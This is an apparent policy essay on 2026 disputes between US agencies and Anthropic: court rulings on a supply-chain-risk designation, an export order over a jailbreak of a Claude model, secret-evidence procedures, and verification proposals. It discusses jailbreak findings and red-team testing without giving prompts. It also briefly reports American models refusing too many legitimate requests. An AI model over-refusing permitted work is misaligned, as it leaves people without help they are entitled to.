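On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its decision. He relied on Anthropic's open admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. In his view, the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The government had abandoned its claim about altering installed models in this case too, but the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

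MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the D.C. Circuit majority rejected Anthropic's due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told the company of the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had let the company object afterwards. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had wanted to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to penalise an American company for openly building safety limits into its product.

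On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic objects that the majority treated the lack of earlier notice as harmless because it "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). No published report since then describes a ruling on the petition, so the section 4713 designation remains in force.

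The two courts' views on notice are easier to reconcile than their results. In the California case, Lin considered a technical mistake that an engineer could have corrected. The D.C. Circuit relied on a feature of Claude that nobody disputed, so an earlier meeting might only have repeated the same disagreement. If the government claims that a model has a dangerous jailbreak, the developer's case would usually be closer to the California one, because the dispute would be about what the model does.

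Neither case appears to have involved secret evidence. In California, the government filed its whole administrative record publicly, and Lin noted that it had offered no evidence that sensitive information had prevented earlier notice. The Clearinghouse's list of D.C. Circuit filings through 26 August shows no classified or sealed submission. Anthropic also held a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Pentagon had granted after 18 months of vetting. These rulings are therefore informative about late and thin evidence, but they don't test the procedure Congress wrote for secret evidence.

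### How judges would read a secret record

That procedure is called ex parte review, in which a judge reads evidence that one side submits and the other may not see. For a designation under section 4713, section 1327 of the same title sets out how it works:

1. Two senior agency officials recommend the designation, in a document that they may classify.
2. The agency notifies the company and gives its reasons only as far as national security and law enforcement interests allow. The company has 30 days to reply. If the head of the agency declares an urgent national security interest, he can act first and give this notice later. Hegseth made such a declaration, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.
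3. The company has 60 days from notice of the decision to file a petition in the D.C. Circuit. No other court can hear it.
4. The government files the record that the official relied on. The company receives the unclassified part, except for anything privileged or protected by another law.
5. The government gives the classified part to the judges alone. It can do the same with privileged law enforcement material and information from foreign intelligence surveillance.
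6. The judges decide whether the designation was lawful. They can find enough support for it in the secret material even if the public record is weak.
7. The secret material stays under seal, and the court returns it to the government when the case ends. The statute forbids anyone to release it to the company "in no event", to use its own emphatic wording.

The last rule applies even to a company with cleared staff, so Anthropic's clearance would not have given it a right to read a secret record about itself.

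The main danger is in step 6. Suppose the secret file contains a log in which Fable 5 writes an attack program. The judges may not realise that the testers used a copy without safeguards, or that an older model can write the same program. The developer's engineers would notice both within minutes, but they can't see the log. The developer can partly make up for this by filing a list of questions for the judges to ask the government about any test in the file, such as which version the testers used.

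Export law has no matching procedure. In a constitutional challenge to an export letter, Commerce could ask the judge to read a classified statement privately. It could also invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps the evidence out of the case. The privilege may leave a developer unable to prove its claim, but the judge doesn't count the excluded evidence against it.

### Earlier rulings on evidence the company couldn't see

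The leading American case is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). In 2012 Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the US Navy used. After a review by CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them, though nobody had shown it the evidence. The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit ruled that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. The government had to tell Ralls what action it was taking, show it the unclassified evidence and give it a chance to respond. It did not have to show Ralls anything classified, and the ruling did not give Ralls its wind farms back.

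The same court extended this approach in August 2026, five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic. The Pentagon had listed Hesai, which makes laser sensors, as a Chinese military company. The D.C. Circuit (2026) held that Hesai should have received the unclassified material and a meaningful chance to respond before the Pentagon made its decision final. The judges refused to treat the error as harmless, but they did not cancel the listing. They sent it back for the Pentagon to follow the proper procedure, and the Pentagon might well list Hesai again afterwards. Anthropic now says that the ruling in its own case conflicts with the court's earlier due process decisions.

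In *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Treasury* (2012), a case about a charity's frozen assets, the Ninth Circuit held that the Treasury could use classified evidence but should have considered ways to reduce the unfairness, such as providing an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a clearance read the documents. A developer in California could cite this ruling to ask for similar measures. The charity itself gained little, because the judges decided that better procedure would not have changed the outcome.

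A company can win in court if the government's public evidence is weak. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company, relying mainly on its investments in 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics". In *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras noted that hundreds of entrepreneurs had received the award, including the leaders of an infant formula company. He suspended the listing because the evidence didn't support it, and the Pentagon soon agreed to drop it. Xiaomi could make this argument because the APA applied to its case. A company that received an export letter would have to find another way to challenge the government's evidence.

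In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the government filed classified evidence, which TikTok's lawyers could not read, to defend a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously but said it had used only the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that he was pleased about this, because secret evidence in court raises "obvious constitutional concerns". The Court didn't decide whether it could have used the classified filings, and Gorsuch's remarks don't bind other judges, but a developer can reasonably cite them to argue that a judge should try to decide its case without secret evidence.

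### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, the Justice and Security Act 2013 lets a minister ask for a closed hearing in a civil case if disclosing evidence would damage national security. The company challenging the decision and its lawyers can't attend, so a law officer appoints a special advocate, a barrister with a security clearance who represents the company's interests but isn't its lawyer. She can talk freely with the company until she reads the secret material. After that, she can't discuss the case with the company unless the court permits, although it can still write to her. She argues that the government should disclose more, and she challenges the evidence in the closed hearing.

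This would help with the stripped-down copy of Fable 5 only if the advocate knew to ask which version the testers had used. Once she has read the prompt, she can't show it to the company's engineers and ask whether it proves anything. The company should therefore brief her on the technology and give her its list of likely mistakes before she opens the file.

Britain's highest court ruled in *AF (No 3)* (2009) that the government must tell people under strict anti-terrorism controls enough about the allegations for them to instruct their advocate. The next year, the Court of Appeal applied that standard to Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had cut off from Britain's financial markets. Courts have required less disclosure in some other kinds of case.

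Bank Mellat's case also shows that secret evidence may add little. In 2013 the Supreme Court held a closed hearing, its first, at the government's insistence. The judges found nothing in the lower court's secret judgment that affected their reasoning. They cancelled the Treasury's order because the Treasury had given the bank no chance to object beforehand and had singled it out without good reason.

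The European Court of Justice has set minimum protections for people challenging decisions based on secret evidence. In *ZZ* (2013), Britain had refused entry to a man with French and Algerian nationality on security grounds. The court ruled that officials could withhold evidence but had to tell him the essence of the grounds against him. A month later, in *Kadi II*, which concerned EU sanctions on a Saudi businessman accused of supporting terrorism, it ruled that officials had to prove at least one of their reasons with solid facts. Judges had to ignore any evidence that officials withheld without good reason. If secrecy was justified, judges could rely on a summary, but had to take into account that the man hadn't been able to answer the full evidence. The court found the reasons unproven and upheld the cancellation of the sanctions.

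Companies have benefited from the same approach. *Council v. Fulmen* (2013) concerned an Iranian firm that the EU had sanctioned for allegedly installing electrical equipment at a nuclear site. The Council, which represents EU governments, produced none of its evidence, saying that it came from confidential sources. The judges cancelled the sanctions.

Under these rules, the spoken account that Anthropic received in June 2026 might have met the minimum in *ZZ*, because officials had told it roughly what the jailbreak was. They would still have had to prove to European judges that the jailbreak made the model dangerous. The rules would help a developer even more with a claim about an adversary. An official who said only that "a hostile service is using your model" would probably have to add something, perhaps the period or the kind of misuse, which would also tell the developer where to search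 its logs.

### What a developer can win, and how soon

| Case | Time from filing | What the company got |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, California | 17 days to a temporary suspension; 171 days to the main ruling | Designation cancelled |
| Anthropic, D.C. Circuit | 30 days to a refusal; 200 days to the main ruling | Nothing so far |
| Xiaomi | 42 days to a temporary suspension; under four months to the end | Removal from the list |
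| Ralls | 22 months to the appeal ruling | Unclassified evidence and a chance to reply |
| Hesai | 27 months to the appeal ruling | The same, while staying on the list |

Going to court isn't always slower than negotiating. Lutnick withdrew his order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after 18 days of argument, repairs and testing. In March, Anthropic's lawyers had taken about as long to get a court to suspend the Pentagon's designation.

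But Anthropic would have had a harder case in June. In March, the president and the defence secretary had publicly attacked the company's politics and rhetoric, and Lin could quote them. Lutnick's letter gave no such reasons, so Anthropic would have had to rely on its history with the administration and on hostile remarks by unnamed officials. It also couldn't have used the APA. By Anthropic's own account, its model was unusually good at finding software flaws, and a judge might have hesitated to put it back on sale after a few days of reading, especially if Commerce had submitted a classified warning.

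A developer is most likely to win a written explanation with the unclassified evidence. *Ralls* and *Hesai* give it a good argument for both if it can first persuade the judge that it had a right protected by due process. The next most likely outcome is a narrower order, perhaps one that lets foreign staff in the United States keep working. A court could suspend the decision completely if officials plainly misread the law or retaliated against the company. The developer is very unlikely to see classified evidence or recover its lost sales.

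Even the most likely win in court would have helped Anthropic less than it would have helped most companies, because on the first night Anthropic had already read what it believed to be Amazon's report. A judge might have made Commerce confirm that the report was the whole unclassified basis for the order. Anthropic badly needed to know that, but its engineers still had to satisfy CAISI and the NSA.

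A developer can keep talking to the government after suing it. In April 2026, while Anthropic's case against the Pentagon was pending, its chief executive and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. A developer should also send its technical objections to the agency in writing before it files suit, or as soon as it learns the reasons for the decision. The Pentagon's lawyers complained that Anthropic had given its technical explanation to the court and not to the department. Judge Lin rejected that argument because Anthropic hadn't known what it was supposed to rebut. A developer that has received even a vague account of the reasons can't count on the same ruling.

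No published account mentions a lawsuit over the June order. Anthropic settled and got its models back sooner than it could have through a full ruling. But the settlement left Commerce free to send another letter, and the next developer to receive one will have no precedent on whether answering a foreigner's question is an export.

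## Arguments for and against secrecy, and ways to let others check

Courts can do little for a developer that receives an export-control letter, so for now Congress and the agencies decide how much of the evidence the developer sees. Many people in this debate accept part of the other side's case.

### The case for secrecy

Anyone who reads a jailbreak prompt can use it. Anthropic objected to the government's secrecy in June, but it hasn't published Amazon's prompts either. When it presented its draft severity scale, Anthropic noted that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or by studying the patch.

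Officials also need tests that developers haven't seen. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which makes tests for AI models, explains that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. They learn the particular questions, so their scores rise even if they haven't otherwise improved. Scale and CAISI therefore held back the data for their new 600-question chemistry test. Scale has a commercial reason to favour private tests, but NIST also uses exclusive data to grade models on a platform it launched in July (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The risk of overfitting is a good reason to protect questions that officials want to reuse, but not to withhold one prompt that has already worked.

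The classic defence of protecting intelligence sources is the US Supreme Court's ruling in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which let the CIA withhold the names of researchers who had worked on a secret programme decades earlier. The justices reasoned that a detail that looks trivial to most readers may mean a lot to a foreign service that already knows the rest. A hacking group, for instance, might work out from the date of a jailbreak test which of its members an agency was watching. But this reasoning has no obvious limit, since almost any detail could be useful to someone who knows the rest.

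Even when a severe flaw is unlikely, waiting for proof can be worse than a short suspension if the flaw could do enough harm. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that courts and legislatures should defer to the executive in emergencies, partly because it can act faster and keep secrets better. They were writing about terrorism, but Lutnick also appealed to urgency when he told Amodei that the Fable 5 problem needed to be solved quickly. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), five Democratic senators criticised the June order but also wrote that the government "cannot be passive" about these capabilities.

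But urgency only justifies acting before the proof is complete, not withholding the proof afterwards. Lutnick could have signed his letter on Friday and sent Anthropic the prompts on Monday.

### The case against secrecy

Secrecy keeps evidence from the people most likely to notice a mistake in it. Pentagon officials believed that Anthropic could alter Claude after the military had installed it. Judge Lin found that the company could have corrected this belief if the officials had first shown it their reasons.

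Secrecy also delays repairs. The NSA knew for years about a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for spying without telling Microsoft. It warned the company in early 2017, after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a patch that March, but many organisations hadn't installed it by May, when criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. The NSA's secrecy protected its operations for a while but left Microsoft's customers exposed to anyone who found the flaw or stole the tool.

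If nobody else can check a claim, officials or rivals can use it for their own ends. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned about this before the June order, in the Lawfare essay *AI Governance by Phone Call*. They wrote that an NSA benchmark closed to the public, combined with a say in who gets early access to models, "hands officials a lever to pick winners and losers". The essay concerned an earlier episode, in which Trump called off the signing of what became Executive Order 14409 about three hours before the ceremony, after David Sacks telephoned him that morning.

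Frazier and Rozenshtein still thought the cyber threat justified the order despite its drawbacks. They objected more to the lack of any settled procedure. Seventeen days before Commerce sent Anthropic its letter, they predicted that when a serious AI cyber threat arrived, the White House would improvise under political pressure and overreach. They wanted Congress to write rules that people could contest.

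According to Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*, the June order was also "apparently triggered by a jailbreak concern and a phone call" from Amazon's Andy Jassy. Amazon sells its own AI models. Nothing published suggests that Jassy acted in bad faith, but if Amazon had exaggerated, outsiders would have had no way to tell.

They also can't tell a sound order from a bad one. The five senators argue that customers and allies who can't predict when Washington will restrict a model will plan around the risk, perhaps by adopting Chinese models. They note that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but this is weak evidence because they don't name the lab and Chinese developers were releasing new models at the time. Their better example is a company that OpenAI's models had broken into in July. It had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused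 too many of its requests. The senators fear that American developers will add even more restrictions if they have to guess what officials want.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the order met none of these principles, and that applying the order's standard across the industry would essentially halt new models, because every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks.

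That last claim is true only if the standard is "any narrow jailbreak". Officials told Axios that they were worried about models as capable as Mythos, a standard that would not have affected most of the industry. But they hadn't published it, so Anthropic had to guess. Anthropic's proposal also doesn't explain how a transparent process would handle facts that officials can't lawfully publish, which is the hardest part of the problem.

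### What CAISI stopped publishing

In June 2026 officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration put Executive Order 14409 into effect. This account comes from Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June that relied on unnamed sources. The instruction came amid worry that people could misuse models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

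Nobody has released the reported instruction that CAISI not publish its model assessments, and later accounts often repeat the claim without adding evidence. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, referred to "reports" of the instruction in a letter and asked officials to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick to justify the instruction. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* states as fact that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing the assessments.

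In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is too broad. Since June the centre has published at least these:

- an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, which NIST lists on the centre's page;
- a joint assessment with UK AISI of another Chinese model, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026);
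- a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The record is consistent with a narrower restriction, under which CAISI can publish methods and criticism of Chinese models but not its findings about American ones. Khanna also cites reports that its newer assessments of Chinese models leave out propaganda and censorship. Even a narrow restriction matters to a developer like Anthropic. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the company's model days before it went offline, and that the results had little influence on the decision. If CAISI had published them, outsiders could have compared the order with what the government's own specialists found.

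CAISI has already shown that it can publish a jailbreak result without revealing a new attack. Its evaluation of DeepSeek's models reported that the most secure of them complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models (NIST, 2025). Britain's AISI goes further by publishing detailed cyber results for openly available models.

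### Where the two sides really disagree

Much of the argument depends on how often officials' warnings are wrong, and nobody has published a count. The flaws that CAISI reported in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 were real. The Pentagon's lawyers dropped its unsupported claim that Anthropic could alter installed models. Amazon's finding was real, but its seriousness is disputed. Three cases are too few to establish a rate, and they aren't a fair sample because companies tend to publicise warnings they have addressed or are contesting. Warnings that developers quietly ignored, rightly or wrongly, don't appear in the record.

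Honest testers can also be wrong. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the specific settings that were tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, says evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Both points apply equally to a developer's rebuttal and an official's warning.

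The case for secrecy also depends on how quickly a developer can repair a jailbreak. If it takes a day, the government gains little by hiding the prompt, but if it takes months, a leak in the meantime could do serious harm. OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within one business day. Anthropic needed at most eighteen days to train and test its new classifier for Fable 5, and spent some of that time negotiating. Other jailbreaks may take much longer, and Anthropic's draft scale allows a higher rating for those that exploit a fundamental capability. Developers can't recall copies of an openly available model that people have already downloaded. A slow repair is a reason to keep the jailbreak from the public for longer, but also to give it to the developer sooner so that work can start.

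Officials may also doubt that they can trust a developer with the evidence. In June, Anthropic gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who described it to journalists within a day. She did this to defend the company, and nobody is known to have used the technique as a result, but an agency with a real secret would take the disclosure into account. Officials might also worry that a developer will block the exact prompt it has seen and ignore variations. However, American and British testers gave Anthropic and OpenAI detailed attacks in 2025, and the National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic its list of warning signs, without any known leak. The Pentagon had also granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. These examples involve two large American companies, so they are weak evidence about whether an agency could trust a new start-up or a developer owned by a foreign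 investor.

### How the government decides whether to disclose software flaws

The US government already has a procedure for a similar problem. When an agency discovers a flaw in commercial software, it may want to keep the flaw for spying, or tell the maker so that everyone's computers become safer. Officials settle this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for which the White House published a charter in November 2017. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies. The process works like this:

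1. An agency that finds a flaw reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it. The flaw must be newly discovered and not publicly known.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five business days to agree or object. If one objects, their experts meet within seven business days to try to resolve it.
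4. If they can't, a board decides, by consensus or else by majority vote. Its members come from about ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury, Homeland Security and the CIA. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the maker within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year.

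Agencies disclose a flaw by default, unless one can demonstrate an overriding interest in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. They consider how widely people use the affected product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and whether the maker can fix it. The US government has said that disclosure is clearly in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases", and Anthropic quotes this line to defend its own policy on vulnerability research.

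Outsiders can't easily check whether officials follow the default of disclosing software flaws. The NSA claimed in 2015 that it disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its internal review, but didn't say how long it had used them first. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but didn't say how many it kept secret.

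A jailbreak may not count as a vulnerability under the charter, which excludes "misuse of available device features" that makes a product behave in a non-standard way. A person jailbreaks a model by typing text into its ordinary input box, so an agency could argue that this is misuse of a feature. It could more easily argue that the model has no flaw in the charter's sense if the jailbreak threatens other people's systems and not the model's own. The charter also exempts information restricted by agreements with foreign governments or private partners. A report like Amazon's might be exempt if the company had set conditions on it.

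The reasons for disclosing by default apply even more strongly to a jailbreak of a hosted model. When Microsoft patches Windows, attackers can study the patch and attack everyone who hasn't installed it. When Anthropic updates a classifier on its own servers, every user gets the new version at once and attackers have no patch to study, although they can see which prompts no longer work. An American agency also has less to lose by disclosing a jailbreak of an American model, since it can ask the developer for a version with fewer safeguards. The agency might still want to withhold a jailbreak that a foreign group is using, so it can keep watching the group.

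The process would need a shorter timetable. If no agency objects, its steps can take thirteen business days, which is longer than Anthropic's dispute with Commerce lasted after the day of the order. The process also decides only whether the maker is told about a flaw, not whether the government may restrict the product in the meantime. Congress could require officials who restrict a model over a jailbreak to give the developer the prompt within, say, two days, unless a board of several agencies agrees to withhold it. Under that rule, Commerce would have needed the board's agreement in June to keep the prompts from Anthropic for more than two days. The rule would do little about claims that an adversary is misusing a model, because the process covers flaws and not the people who exploit them.

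### Proposals for letting someone else check

The simplest proposal is a deadline for written reasons. The five senators asked the administration to explain what notice a company gets, how it can submit technical evidence, how long officials have to decide, what standards apply in emergencies, and how the company can appeal. A rule might give officials three days to state in writing which behaviour concerns them, which version of the model they tested, and what would end the restriction. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had this information by 15 June. A deadline would still let officials act at once, and it would help developers, who can't fix a problem they haven't been told about.

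A deadline for giving reasons doesn't guarantee that the reasons are true or specific. Officials could meet it by writing only that "the model can assist offensive cyber operations." Congress would also have to decide what happens if officials miss the deadline. If the order lapses automatically, a dangerous model might return to use because officials were late. If nothing happens, officials can ignore the deadline. Requiring a more senior official to renew the order in person every few days would put some pressure on the agency without either risk.

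A shared severity threshold would address the complaint that officials treat companies differently. The senators want criteria that separate isolated jailbreaks, fixable vulnerabilities and capabilities that create unacceptable risk. If officials had to find that a jailbreak reached a set level before restricting a model, they would have to explain why one company's jailbreak qualified and another's didn't. Anthropic's draft scale or the Frontier Model Forum's framework could supply the levels, though companies that the rule would cover wrote both.

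A threshold alone would not have ended the June dispute, because Amazon's finding could score zero or well above it depending on which tools the assessor assumes an attacker already has. Officials would need to settle that assumption first. If they share only the score, the developer has to take it on trust, so a threshold works best when someone besides the officials can see the evidence behind the score.

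An independent evaluator with a security clearance could check the evidence. An evaluator who had received Amazon's prompts on 12 June might have run them on Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model over the weekend, and told both sides whether the danger was particular to Fable 5. This would catch some errors and give the public a reason to believe the result, without making the attack public. It wouldn't help Anthropic's engineers build a fix unless the evaluator could also describe the behaviour to them.

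The evaluator would have to be independent of both the government and the developer, but most proposals deal only with the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that companies no longer choose their own. Transformer describes a draft bill under which CAISI would license independent organisations to audit models, although developers wouldn't have to follow the auditors' recommendations. NPR found that today's evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess, and may have conflicts of interest. An evaluator with a security clearance would have a similar problem with the government, which could revoke the clearance if it disliked the evaluator's conclusions. A fixed term and funding from Congress would reduce that risk. But if one agency chose the evaluator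 for each case, it could still pick someone likely to agree with it.

An advocate for the developer would go further, because she would represent its interests. Britain's special advocates do this in closed hearings, and since 2015 the American court that approves intelligence surveillance has been able to appoint cleared outsiders to argue points that the government's lawyers might not raise. In disputes about models, the advocate should be an engineer or work with one. Having an advocate answers the objection that errors go uncorrected, at least for errors she recognises. But once she has read the evidence, she can't freely discuss it with the people who know the model best, so she can't help them repair the model. Export law also provides no hearing for her to attend, so Congress would have to create one.

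### Committing to evidence without revealing it

Officials could also publish a cryptographic commitment to their evidence on the day they act. They would use a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The published value would be

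C = SHA-256(r ‖ E),

where E is the evidence, r is a long random number that officials keep secret, ‖ means joining the two together, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. Months later, officials give E and r to a judge. Her staff recompute the hash, and if it matches C, the file is exactly the one that existed when officials published C.

The random number r matters because a jailbreak prompt can be short. Without r, someone could write a million likely prompts, hash them all in about a second, and look for a match.

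Officials can also arrange the commitment so that they can reveal one item and keep the others secret. Suppose the file has eight items, including the prompt, the output and the name of the source. Officials hash each item with its own random number. They then join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until one hash is left, which they publish. To prove that the prompt was in the file, they give the developer the prompt, its random number and three of the other hashes. The developer can use these to recompute the published hash without learning anything about the source.

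Publishing a hash of the evidence file alongside a decision addresses the suspicion that officials decided first and gathered the evidence later. An official told Axios that the government had run its own tests on Fable 5, but didn't say whether they came before or after Lutnick signed his letter. If Commerce had published a hash with the letter, a judge could confirm that the file hadn't changed since then and see whether it included the tests.

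A published hash of the evidence doesn't show that the evidence is true, or that officials included the results that went against them. Officials could also publish hashes of several different files and later reveal the most convenient one, so a rule would have to allow only one numbered hash for each order. The hash is useless if nobody can make officials reveal the file, so someone outside the agency, such as a judge or a cleared evaluator, would need a legal right to see the file by a fixed date. Even then, the developer couldn't act on the evidence until officials revealed the prompt.
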